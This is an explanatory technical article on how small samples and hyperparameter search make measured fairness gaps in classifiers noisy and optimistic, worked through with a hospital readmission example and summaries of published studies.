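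Wainer and Cawley set limits on this conclusion. Their algorithms had only one to three hyperparameters, and they were less confident about comparing algorithms with very different numbers of hyperparameters. Gradient boosting, which had the most, ranked third under nested cross-validation but first under flat cross-validation, perhaps because the extra flexibility made its score more optimistic. They also said their result did not apply to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another.

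Part of the argument also applies to fairness gaps. If the hospital is choosing among 20 configurations, the outer loop does not affect which one it uses, because the final search runs on all the data without that loop. The outer loop's 405 fits only test the procedure, so a hospital that will never report its gap or compare it with a limit could skip them.

Wainer and Cawley's evidence on comparing algorithms applies less well to the gap, because their experiment measured only accuracy. Accuracy uses every patient in a fold, while the TPR for group B depends on 8 people, so there is a greater risk of a misleadingly good score by chance. Fairness searches are also often more flexible than those Wainer and Cawley tested, covering several model types, ways of resampling the data and penalty strengths. They judged whether a loss was negligible by comparing it with the error in estimating accuracy.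 The same approach would be too lenient for the gap, because the error in estimating it can be so large that even a serious increase in unfairness would count as negligible.

Fairness decisions tend to depend on the size of the gap as well as the ranking. If the hospital's limit is 0.10, it needs to know whether the chosen model is likely to meet that limit, and it can't tell from an optimistic score. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) warns that models chosen on validation data may no longer satisfy a fairness constraint on test data or in use.

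A single test set can give a reliable estimate of the gap without nesting if it is large enough and the developer uses it only once, after making every other choice. But a test set of 200 patients from this hospital would include only 8 returning patients from group B. Nested cross-validation tests on all 40 of these patients, a few at a time. Including 40 in a single test set would require another 1,000 patients.

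## How much does the gap vary in small samples?

Model E has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, so its true equalised-odds gap is zero. If the hospital measured the gap on one inner fold of 200 patients, the result would still be about 0.15 on average. This is entirely due to chance, mostly from the 8 returning patients in group B.

### The standard error of a TPR difference

Suppose a classifier catches each returning patient in a group independently with probability p, its true TPR for that group. If n patients in the group return, the number it catches follows a binomial distribution, and the measured TPR has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which shows how far the measured TPR typically falls from p.

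The two groups contain different patients, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If the true TPRs are a in group A and b in group B, and n and m patients return, then

standard error of the TPR difference = √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m]

Only returning patients count towards n and m. An inner fold has 48 of them in group A and 8 in group B, so for model E the standard error is

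√(0.1875/48 + 0.1875/8) = √(0.0039 + 0.0234) = 0.165

Group B contributes six-sevenths of the variance. Adding 8 more returning patients from group B would reduce the standard error to 0.125, while adding 48 more from group A would reduce it only to 0.159. Even with unlimited data on group A, the standard error would be 0.153.

Pooling the four inner folds gives 192 returning patients in A and 32 in B. This is four times as many as in one fold, so the standard error halves to 0.083. The calculation assumes that the four models trained in the inner loop have the same true rates, which holds only roughly.

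### Why a fair classifier shows a gap

Absolute gaps drop the signs of chance differences, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel and the average is too high. When a normally distributed difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, its average absolute value is

σ × √(2/π), or about 0.80σ

Model E's expected TPR gap is therefore 0.13 on one inner fold and 0.07 when the hospital pools all four. These figures rely on a normal approximation, and eight patients are very few for that. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that differences of this kind approach a normal distribution as samples grow, but its test for demographic parity uses the normal approximation only when there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative labels both inside and outside the group. Exact binomial probabilities also give 0.13 for one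 fold, so the approximation works well here for the average gap.

Taking the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps adds more upward bias, because the maximum picks whichever rate chance has distorted more. Write x for the TPR difference and y for the FPR difference. Then

max(|x|, |y|) = (|x + y| + |x − y|) / 2

The patients who return and those who stay well are different people, so x and y are independent. Both x + y and x − y then have a variance equal to the sum of the variances of x and y. On an inner fold, the FPR difference has a standard error of 0.080, from 112 well patients in A and 32 in B. The expected equalised-odds gap is

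0.80 × √(0.165² + 0.080²) ≈ 0.15

The mean of the two absolute gaps is less biased, with an expected value of 0.10. A signed average is unbiased, but real differences with opposite signs can cancel out.

Averaging over folds makes the result steadier but doesn't remove the bias. The fold-averaged TPR gap for model E settles around 0.13, however many times the hospital repeats the procedure. The expected gap also depends on the number of folds. With the same 800 patients and the same true rates, it would be 0.09 with two folds and 0.19 with eight. Pooling the folds gives 0.07 in every case.

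The bias is smaller when the true gap is larger, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of the difference. If model P's true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.70, the expected measurements compare with model E's as follows:

| | Model E | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| True TPR gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected fold-averaged gap, four inner folds | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Expected pooled gap, four inner folds | 0.07 | 0.11 |

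So a true difference of 0.10 between the models shrinks to about 0.03 in the fold-averaged gap and 0.04 in the pooled gap.

### More groups, more bias

With more than two groups, the range tends to depend on the groups whose samples happen to give unusually high or low rates. In an example from *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024), combining three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produces 2,592 groups. With so many groups, some may contain only one person, and a classifier's accuracy on such a group can only be 0 or 1.

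Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this bias in six common summaries of group differences, including the range, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and the variance between groups. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups, with true rates evenly spaced between a lower limit, which they varied, and 0.9. Across 1,000 simulations of each situation, every summary overestimated the true differences on average, even when all the groups had the same true rate. The error grew with the number of groups, because each group then had fewer people.

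This can mislead someone who compares two sensitive attributes. If a model's true rates vary as much across 15 age groups as across 40 language groups, and the same people are spread evenly across each set, the differences between languages will look larger. Lum and colleagues warn that exaggerated differences can also lead developers to give up more accuracy than necessary to reduce them.

The variance is the easiest of the six to correct, because its expected value has a simple form:

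expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 0.80, the true variance between groups is zero, but each measured rate has a sampling variance of 0.80 × 0.20/50 = 0.0032. The measured rates therefore have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, and a normal approximation puts their expected range at about 28 points. Subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance corrects the measured variance between groups.

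### Why bootstrap intervals missed the truth

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing people at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculating the result many times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Lum and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 groups. The groups either all had 50 people or ranged in size from 10 to 90. The true rate was either 0.8 in every group or varied across groups from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often the interval contained the true variance.

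| Group sizes | True rates | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups had the same true rate, the ordinary intervals never included zero difference. Subtracting the sampling variance once did not fix this, because a bootstrap adds a second round of noise. The original sample has already moved each group's rate away from the truth, and every resample moves it again. For a true rate p in a group of n people, the variance of a resampled rate is

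2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

This is almost twice the original sampling variance. The double correction subtracts an estimate of this larger amount from each bootstrap result.

The choice of estimator also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model on 70% of the 48,842 records in Adult and tested it on the rest, with 87.3% accuracy. They compared five racial groups and eight age groups. The oldest age group had about 15 people in the test data, and even fewer positives. The uncorrected intervals for variation in the TPR excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities, but both intervals included zero after the double correction. The true TPRs may still differ, but there was not enough evidence to establish this.

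The same idea works with two groups if the hospital subtracts the sampling variance from the squared gap. Model P's measured TPR gap on all 1,000 patients is 0.10, so its square is 0.010. Subtracting the estimated sampling variance of 0.006 leaves 0.004, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.06. On one inner fold, the sampling variance is about 0.03, so a measured gap below about 0.17 would give a corrected estimate of zero. The correction removes the bias from the squared gap, but some bias remains in the gap itself and in the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

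### Repeating a study at four sample sizes

In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) measured how unstable gaps are in practice. They trained language models to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography. From a dataset of about 400,000 biographies, they drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes and trained a separate model on each sample, 200 in all. Every sample had the same mix of men and women in each occupation as the full dataset. They used 70% of each sample for training and 30% for testing.

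Only 15% of the surgeons were women. The number of people the model labelled as surgeons in the test data was small even when the full sample was large:

| Biographies in the sample | People labelled as surgeons in the test data |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41 |
| 20,000 | 115 |
| 50,000 | 334 |
| 120,000 | 903 |

A sample of 10,000 biographies contained 51 female surgeons, so the test data included only about 15. Most samples showed a lower TPR for women, but some of the smaller ones showed the opposite. A researcher with only one of those smaller samples could have reported discrimination against the wrong sex. The average gap also changed with sample size. For physicians, about half of whom were women, the largest samples showed a lower TPR for men, which the researchers had not expected.

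This variation comes from differences between the models as well as test-set noise, because each sample produced a different model. The models trained on the smallest samples were much worse at identifying surgeons, so some of the change in the average gap may have been real. The largest samples each contained about 30% of the full dataset, so they shared many biographies. The gap would probably have varied more across independent samples of that size.

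Jourdan and colleagues found that gaps in the positive-label rate varied less than TPR gaps, and recommended them for small datasets. The positive-label rate is calculated from everyone in a group, while the TPR uses only the actual positives. But a gap in the positive-label rate measures demographic parity, so even a precise estimate wouldn't show a hospital whether it misses a larger share of the sick patients in one group than in another. The researchers acknowledge that a metric's meaning may matter more than its stability.

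Even the positive-label rate can be too unstable for a pass-or-fail rule. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times and trained a new model each time. For one small group defined by several attributes, the difference exceeded the rule's limit of 0.10 in roughly half the splits.

### How many positives are enough?

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, rearrange the standard error formula to find how many people a study needs. For measures such as the TPR, they generally suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1, which means estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points either way. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time, so

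positives needed = p(1 − p) × (1.96/0.05)²

For a TPR of 0.75, this is about 290 returning patients. The hospital has 40 in group B. With a base rate of 0.20, it would need about 1,440 patients from group B to reach 290, or 7,200 altogether if the groups kept their present proportions. To have 290 in every inner fold, it would need about 36,000 patients altogether.

Estimating the difference between two TPRs to the same precision takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. If group A has six returning patients for every one in group B, the hospital would need about 340 returning patients in B and 2,000 in A.

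These calculations require a guess at the true TPR. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a method for modelling biased labels, avoids the guess by using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true rate and doesn't rely on a normal approximation. The paper calculates that 184 actual positives in the sensitive group are enough to estimate a label-error rate to within 10 points with 95% confidence, and the same number would work for a TPR. The normal formula gives only about 72 for a TPR of 0.75, so a guarantee for any true rate takes more than twice as many positives. For a margin of 5 points, Hoeffding's inequality gives nearly 740.

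Medical researchers often plan for numbers like these. *Development of a multicentre cohort study to understand the role of MRI* describes a study of bone and joint infection in children. The researchers planned to collect records of 6,000 suspected cases and expected about 408 to have both a confirmed infection and an ultrasound scan, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 74.1% to within 4.3 percentage points. A fairness comparison would need similar numbers in each group.

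Many fairness studies use small samples. Petersen and colleagues tested a model that predicts reoffending on about 930 young people in Catalonia and compared 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 members. Even with this minimum size, the measurements were so uncertain that reliable statements about fairness were nearly impossible. They argue that including enough people from each group in the test data is at least as important as including them in the training data.

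Leaving out small groups can make a model look fairer than it is, because removing a group can never increase the range. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that discarding data about group membership should not improve a model's score on a fairness metric. By that standard, a range is safe to use only if researchers decide which groups to include before seeing the results.

### Uneven steps and smoothing

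On an inner fold, group B's measured TPR can take only nine values, because only eight of the group's patients return. A few more patients don't always make the measured TPR more likely to be close to the true one. If the true TPR is 0.75 and 10 patients return, the measured TPR has a 53% chance of being within 5 percentage points of it, because 7/10 and 8/10 are both close enough. With 11 patients, only 8/11 is close enough, and the chance falls to 26%.

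In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) call these irregular changes "jaggedness" and treat them as part of what they call sample-size-induced bias. This bias is the shift in the possible scores, and in the probability of each, as the number of people changes. It doesn't mean that a measured TPR is too high or too low on average. Two groups of different sizes can therefore have different distributions of measured TPRs even if a classifier treats them identically.

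Their remedy, cross-prior smoothing, adds a small number of imaginary people to a group's confusion matrix, in the proportions found among everyone outside the group. For each of the four cells,

smoothed count = (observed count + λ × reference share) × n/(n + λ)

where n is the number of people in the group and λ is the number of imaginary people. Briscoe and colleagues found that values of λ from 5 to 20 worked well, while values of 40 or more tended to do worse than 10. They recommend a reference group of at least 100 people.

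Suppose model E catches 4 of group B's 8 returning patients in an inner fold and 36 of group A's 48. The measured TPRs are 0.50 for group B and 0.75 for group A. With λ = 10, the hospital adds ten imaginary patients to group B. As in group A, 30% of them return, and the model catches 75% of those who do. Group B's smoothed TPR is therefore (4 + 2.25)/(8 + 3) = 0.57, and the TPR gap falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

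Briscoe and colleagues tested the smoothing method on the COMPAS data and on US census income data. They took groups whose confusion matrices were already known, repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 150 people from them, and compared the results with the full group's scores. The method reduced the mean squared error in every experiment and for all 15 metrics, including the TPR and FPR, though it helped least with the FPR. A simpler form of smoothing, which adds one person to each cell of the confusion matrix, sometimes made the estimates worse.

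However, smoothing shrinks real gaps as well as chance ones, because it pulls the groups' estimates together. In this fold, it multiplies every TPR gap by 8/11, whichever configuration the hospital tests. A true gap of 0.10 would give an average signed difference of about 0.07. The order of the configurations by TPR gap would stay the same, so smoothing wouldn't help the hospital choose between them on that measure. It could only change which ones met a fixed limit. The experiments measured errors in individual groups' scores, so they don't show that smoothing gives a better estimate of the difference between groups.

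### Training the same configuration again

The binomial formula assumes a fixed classifier, but training the same configuration twice can produce different classifiers because training often involves random choices, such as a neural network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested which random choices in training most affect the gap. They trained small neural networks to predict high incomes from US census data, keeping the training and test data fixed, and measured the mean of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps between women and men. The final gap varied little across 50 runs that changed only the initial weights, but across 50 runs that changed only the order of the data, it varied about as much as when both changed.

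They also measured the gap after each pass through the training data. Across runs with the same data order, the gap rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 across runs with the same initial weights but different data orders. The last examples a network processed had a particularly strong influence. Women with high incomes, the smallest of the four groups by sex and income, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their predictions change during training.

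Ganesh and colleagues found that the gaps at successive stages of one long training run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps from 200 separate runs. A developer could therefore estimate the effect of data order on the gap without training many networks, by saving and testing one network after each of its later passes through the data.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared the effect of the seed with that of a design setting, audio compression. They adapted a speech recognition model using every combination of three compression levels and three seeds, and measured differences in word error rates, not TPRs. The seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. A developer who trained the model once at each compression level would therefore have been comparing mostly seeds.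 For the gender and age gaps, however, compression explained 87.5% and 90.8% of the variation.

A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues increased one set of test recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the bootstrap interval for a measure of disparity became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds barely changed. Adapting the model on 960 hours of speech instead of 460 helped more. The seed had a larger effect than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with the smaller training set, and in only 6 with the larger one. The larger training set was also more varied, so its size may not be the only reason.

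In the hospital's inner folds, sampling error would probably matter much more than variation from retraining. If retraining gave model E's TPR difference a standard deviation of 0.03, about the same as for the gaps in Tan and colleagues' image classifiers, the total standard deviation on one inner fold would rise only from 0.165 to 0.168. With a test set large enough to reduce the sampling error to 0.01, the total would be 0.032, and almost all of it would come from retraining.

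The training method matters too. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that variation between trained models causes much of the unfairness that researchers observe in classification, including in models that don't use deep learning. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods for reducing unfairness while varying the seeds and hyperparameters, and found that no method was consistently the best. A benchmark that tested each method with only one set of hyperparameters could favour one of them by accident.

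But some models hardly change when retrained with a different seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports 20 runs of a fairness correction based on logistic regression, a much simpler type of model than a neural network. The TPR and FPR for each gender were the same in every run. The "Unknown" gender category contained only 42 people, and its TPR was 0.667 each time. Every run used the same 42 people, so repeating the training did not make the estimate of the TPR more precise.

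## Why can the smallest inner-fold gap pick the wrong model?

A hyperparameter search measures each configuration's gap with some error, then keeps the configuration with the smallest measured gap. Often, error has made that configuration's gap look smaller. Its inner-fold gap is therefore usually smaller than its true gap, so reporting it makes the model look fairer than it is. The chosen configuration may also be less fair than one the search rejected.

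### Twenty equally unfair configurations

Suppose the hospital compares 20 configurations on one outer training set of 800 patients, and all 20 have true TPRs of 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B. For simplicity, the hospital looks only at the TPR gap, whose true value is always 0.10. It pools the inner folds' predictions, which cover 192 returning patients from A and 32 from B, so each configuration's measured TPR difference has a standard error of 0.086.

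With this much noise, about one configuration in ten will have a measured gap below 0.02 by chance. If the configurations' errors are independent, the smallest of the 20 gaps will be about 0.01 on average. The selection optimism is therefore 0.09, which is most of the true gap. It grows with the size of the search:

| Configurations compared | Expected smallest gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
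| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

Choosing the configuration with the highest accuracy would be much less misleading, because accuracy is calculated from all 800 patients. If all 20 configurations were truly 80% accurate, the highest measured accuracy would average about 83%.

Real configurations often miss the same patients, because the hospital tests them all on the same group, so their errors are correlated. This correlation reduces the optimism but doesn't remove it. With a correlation of 0.8 between the measured differences, the smallest of 20 gaps would average about 0.05, still only half the true gap.

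Setting a limit on the gap doesn't avoid the problem. With a limit of 0.05, about five of the 20 configurations would, on average, appear to have a gap below it. If the hospital chose the most accurate of these, it would report a model that appeared to meet the limit but had a true gap of 0.10.

The optimism also depends on the type of model. Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, simulated datasets of 40 cases with 1,000 meaningless features, so every classifier had a true error rate of 0.50. After tuning, the winning configuration's cross-validation error averaged 0.462 for decision trees and 0.425 for a nearest-neighbour method. A developer comparing these errors would prefer the nearest-neighbour method, although neither method could do better than chance. In another simulation, with 100 cases and some informative features among 2,000, the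 winning configuration's cross-validation error averaged 0.359 and its true error averaged 0.408.

### When the less fair configuration wins

The hospital's choice among the 20 configurations did no harm, because they were all equally unfair. Suppose instead that it has two configurations, with true gaps of 0.04 and 0.10. Group A has the higher TPR in both, and the measured TPR difference has a standard error of 0.086 in each. If the errors are independent, the less fair configuration will have the smaller measured gap about 36% of the time. On a single inner fold, where the standard error is twice as large, this happens about 46% of the time, which is close to chance. Choosing the smaller fold-averaged gap over four folds selects the less fair configuration about 40% of the time.

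Testing both configurations on the same patients helps less than it would for accuracy. If a sample contains unusually easy patients, both accuracies rise and their order usually stays the same. But absolute gaps can change order even when both differences move by the same amount. Suppose group B's returning patients in the sample are unusually easy to identify, which raises the group's measured TPR by 0.08 for both configurations. Group A's lead falls from 0.04 to −0.04 in the fairer configuration and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other. The measured gaps are then 0.04 and 0.02, so the search selects the less fair one. It would make this mistake about 28% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, and about 21% of the time even if they were perfectly correlated.

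A larger search can make a good configuration harder to find. If one configuration has a true gap of 0.04 and 19 others have true gaps of 0.10, any of the 19 could have the smallest inner-fold gap by chance. With independent errors, the search would select the fairest configuration only about one time in twelve, compared with one in twenty for a random choice.

### Why variance matters as much as bias

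The standard account of this problem is by Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They start from the usual way of dividing the error of an estimate:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

To choose between configurations, a search only needs to rank them correctly. Scoring every configuration 0.05 too high doesn't change the ranking, but noise can, because it differs from one sample to the next. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that low variance is at least as important as low bias, and that a biased score with little noise can lead to better choices than a noisy score that is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

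The fold-averaged gap is noisy, and its upward bias shrinks the real differences between configurations' scores. To pick the right configuration reliably, the noise has to be small compared with those differences. Low variance alone isn't enough, because a score that was the same for every configuration would have no variance but couldn't distinguish between them.

Cawley and Talbot used artificial data to show the effect of variance. They kept the training set fixed and chose two hyperparameters of a classifier separately on each of 100 validation sets of 64 cases. Averaged over these sets, the scores closely matched the true errors, so the estimate had little bias. But the settings chosen on individual sets produced models that ranged from far too simple to badly overfitted. When each validation set had 256 cases, the chosen settings were much closer to the best ones.

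They also found that searching for longer can produce a worse model. In 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases, they adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce a four-fold cross-validation error. On average, that error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the search began to fit peculiarities of the sample.

Adding hyperparameters can also lead to choosing a worse model. On 13 benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all features with a version that had a separate setting for each feature. The simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, even though the other version could match it by making all its settings equal, and so would do no worse with perfect tuning. On the heart disease data, separate settings improved the selection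 score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

These experiments used classification error and squared error, but the same reasoning applies to the equalised-odds gap. The risk of picking the wrong model is greater when the gap depends on only 32 returning patients in one group.

### What the outer folds correct

The smallest inner gap tends to understate the chosen configuration's unfairness. The outer folds correct this, because their patients' data were not used to choose it. In the example with 20 equally unfair configurations, the smallest inner gap would average 0.01, while the pooled outer gap would average about 0.11, close to the true 0.10.

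Cawley and Talbot measured the effect of leaving this correction out. For each of the 13 datasets, they first chose two hyperparameters using all the data, then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those values fixed. They compared the result with what they got by choosing the values again in every fold. Choosing them first produced a lower error estimate on every dataset. The difference was usually less than a third of a percentage point, but it reached 1.2 points on the breast cancer data and was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

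The outer folds don't improve the choice of configuration. If the search selects a configuration with a true gap of 0.10 when another has a true gap of 0.04, the outer result will probably be close to 0.10. The hospital will learn that its search produces unfair models, but not that the search rejected a fairer one.

If different configurations win in different outer folds, the differences between them are probably small compared with the noise. This is harmless if the configurations are equally good, but otherwise the search may often miss the best one. In the example with true gaps of 0.04 and 0.10, the fairer configuration would win in all five outer folds only about 11% of the time if the five choices were independent. In practice the same configuration will win in all five folds more often than independence would imply, because any two outer training sets share 600 of their 800 patients.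 This overlap also means that a configuration may win every time because of chance features of the shared patients.

The correction also fails if the hospital uses the outer results to revise the search. Suppose it gets an outer gap of 0.11, changes the range of hyperparameters and repeats the nested cross-validation, hoping for a gap below 0.05. If every version of the search produces models with a true TPR gap of 0.10, each version has about a 23% chance of reaching this target by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions reaches it is 73%. The outer folds have then become validation data, and the hospital has no unused patients to check the result.

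Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, derived a limit on how misleading this kind of reuse can be. Their result concerns demographic parity, so it compares positive-label rates instead of error rates. Let p and q be the two groups' shares of the population, n the number of people in the sample, and κ an upper limit on how much information the chosen model carries about those people. The average distance between the measured gap and the true gap is then at most

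(1/p + 1/q) × √[(κ + ln 2) / (2n)]

If the hospital fixes 20 trained models in advance and uses the data only to pick one, κ is at most ln 20, or about 3. With 800 validation patients, 80% of them from group A, the limit is 0.30. The hospital would need about 29,000 patients to lower it to 0.05. The same argument applies to TPRs if the group shares are replaced with the shares of patients who are in each group and return, 24% and 4%. The limit for 800 patients is then above 1, which is uninformative because the TPR gap cannot exceed 1.

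These limits have to cover the worst case, so the typical error is much smaller. The formula is more useful for showing what makes a measured gap unreliable. Rare groups increase 1/p or 1/q, and each new use of the same data can add to κ. Zamani and colleagues count decisions about when to stop a search among these uses, and they warn that publishing validation scores or per-group results without counting them can invalidate the guarantee.

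### Fairness results that change with the split

Several studies show how much fairness results depend on which people are in the training and test sets. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested three methods for reducing unfairness on nine datasets. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times, giving 100 splits for each dataset, and trained random forests with default hyperparameters. They did not use an equalised-odds gap, but measured fairness with ratios between two groups, such as the ratio of their false positive rates or of the shares of their positive predictions that were correct.

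On nearly all the datasets, the results varied widely between splits, and a method that improved fairness on one split often made it worse on another. The uncertainty in the fairness metric was usually about ten times as large as that in accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues also derived a formula in which the variance rises as one group becomes rarer, and found the same pattern in a simulation with 20,000 artificial records. Their study shows how noisy the scores used in a hyperparameter search would be, but it doesn't measure selection optimism because they didn't tune any hyperparameters.

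Agrawal and colleagues then tried applying the methods at less than full strength. Reweighing, for example, gives some training examples more weight than others to offset the link between group and outcome. At half strength, each weight moves halfway from 1 to its full value. Partial debiasing produced fairer classifiers on new data than full debiasing in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method. They attribute this to variance, because a strict fairness requirement makes the fitted model depend more on the particular sample. But the strength is another hyperparameter, so if a developer picks the value that looks fairest, the fairness estimate will again be optimistic.

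A favourable split can also make the least fair type of model look like the fairest. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, used ten random splits of Boston mortgage data to train four types of model to reduce the difference in positive-label rates between women and men (a demographic parity measure). The table shows each model's average difference over the ten splits and its difference on the split that suited logistic regression best.

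| Model | Average over ten splits | Most favourable split for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was on average twice as unfair as the other models, but someone who saw only one particular split would have chosen it as the fairest. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression again had the largest average difference, at 9.2%, although the other models were close at 8.1% to 8.9%. On its best split, its difference was only 0.8%.

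Black and colleagues use the term *d-hacking* (discrimination hacking) for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Both can happen by accident, but a company could also d-hack on purpose, by reporting a lucky split instead of trying to find a fairer model. They point out that US courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not just chance, and argue that companies claiming their models are fair should face similar scrutiny.

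A related problem arises during training. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared unfairness on training data and new data, using neural networks trained on the COMPAS and Adult datasets. They measured demographic parity and equalised odds, using the sum of the two absolute gaps for equalised odds. On COMPAS, unfairness was noticeably greater on the test data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small, both for ordinary training and for three methods designed to improve demographic parity. Some of these methods slightly narrowed the difference between training and test unfairness, while others widened it, in some cases to twice the difference for ordinary training.

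This problem comes from the training algorithm fitting the model to the sample, whereas selection optimism comes from the hyperparameter search. Measuring the gap on held-out patients removes the first problem but not the second. Both are worse when one group has few people. Laakom and colleagues derive a theoretical limit for equalised odds that depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label, which at the hospital would be group B's returning patients.

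### Trade-offs that fail on test data

Keeping the whole Pareto front doesn't prevent these errors, because the search builds the front from measured scores. In the earlier hospital example, configuration L had an accuracy of 0.83 and a gap of 0.09, while M had 0.81 and 0.05. If those were inner-fold estimates and M's true gap was 0.10, L would be better on both measures and M would not belong on the front.

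Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Mind the Gap* with 1,000 records from the German credit data. They used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and tuned random forests by random search. They measured precision (PPV) and recall (TPR), so the experiment did not test fairness.

Two hypervolumes were calculated from the test results of the models on the validation front. The optimistic version assumes that the user picks models that remain on the front in the test results, while the pessimistic version assumes that the user picks the ones that turned out worst. If all the models remained on the front, the two hypervolumes would be equal.

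| Configurations tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic test hypervolume | Pessimistic test hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

The validation front kept improving as the search went on, but between 200 and 500 configurations the pessimistic test result fell, and the difference between the two test results tripled to 0.066. A user who made an unlucky choice of model would therefore have done worse after the larger search than after the smaller one. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single dataset with 200 test cases.

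Feurer and colleagues note that limits have the same weakness. A hospital that chooses from a Pareto front faces the greatest danger at the end with the smallest gaps, because configurations there are the most likely to have got their position by luck.

### When the patients change

Selection optimism can occur even when future patients come from the same population as past ones. A model's gap can also grow because the population changes, and the outer folds cannot be used to measure that growth.

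Black and colleagues tested this separately by training and testing four types of model on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applying them to a more rural part of the region. The difference in positive-label rates between women and men rose from 1.0% to 5.9% for the random forest, from 1.1% to 2.7% for the support vector machine and from 8.7% to 30.6% for logistic regression. They repeated the experiment with models that predicted income, trained on data from California and applied to Tennessee. The difference increased for all eight models in the two experiments.

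The fairest model changed as well. The random forest had the smallest difference in Suffolk County, and the support vector machine had the smallest in the rural area. This is weaker evidence, because the two were only 0.1 percentage points apart in Suffolk County. Similarly, the two fairest income models were almost level in California and changed places in Tennessee.

Some changes in the population affect demographic parity but not equalised odds. If a larger share of group B's patients start returning to hospital, but the characteristics of returning and non-returning patients stay the same, the group's TPR and FPR don't change. Its positive-label rate rises because the model flags returning patients more often than others. The equalised-odds gap changes if the characteristics of returning or non-returning patients change. For example, a new clinic might prevent the readmissions that were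 easiest to predict in group B, leaving mostly returning patients whom the model tends to miss.

The hospital can tell the two problems apart by where the gap grows. A much larger gap on the outer folds than on the inner ones suggests selection optimism, and testing the same model on more patients from the original population would give a more accurate figure. If the gap is much larger on new patients than on the outer folds, the population may have changed, and more data from the original population would not correct the estimate for new patients. Because the outer folds include only 40 returning patients from group B, either increase could also be due to chance.

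## How can the choice be made more reliable?

The hospital can reduce the noise in its measured gaps or adopt a selection rule that allows for it. Either step can make a bad choice less likely, but small differences between configurations will remain hard to see because each outer training set still has only 32 returning patients from group B.

### Pool the predictions and repeat the splits

Pooling the inner folds' predictions before computing the gap makes the choice more reliable without extra training. For model P, it reduces the standard error of the TPR difference to 0.086.

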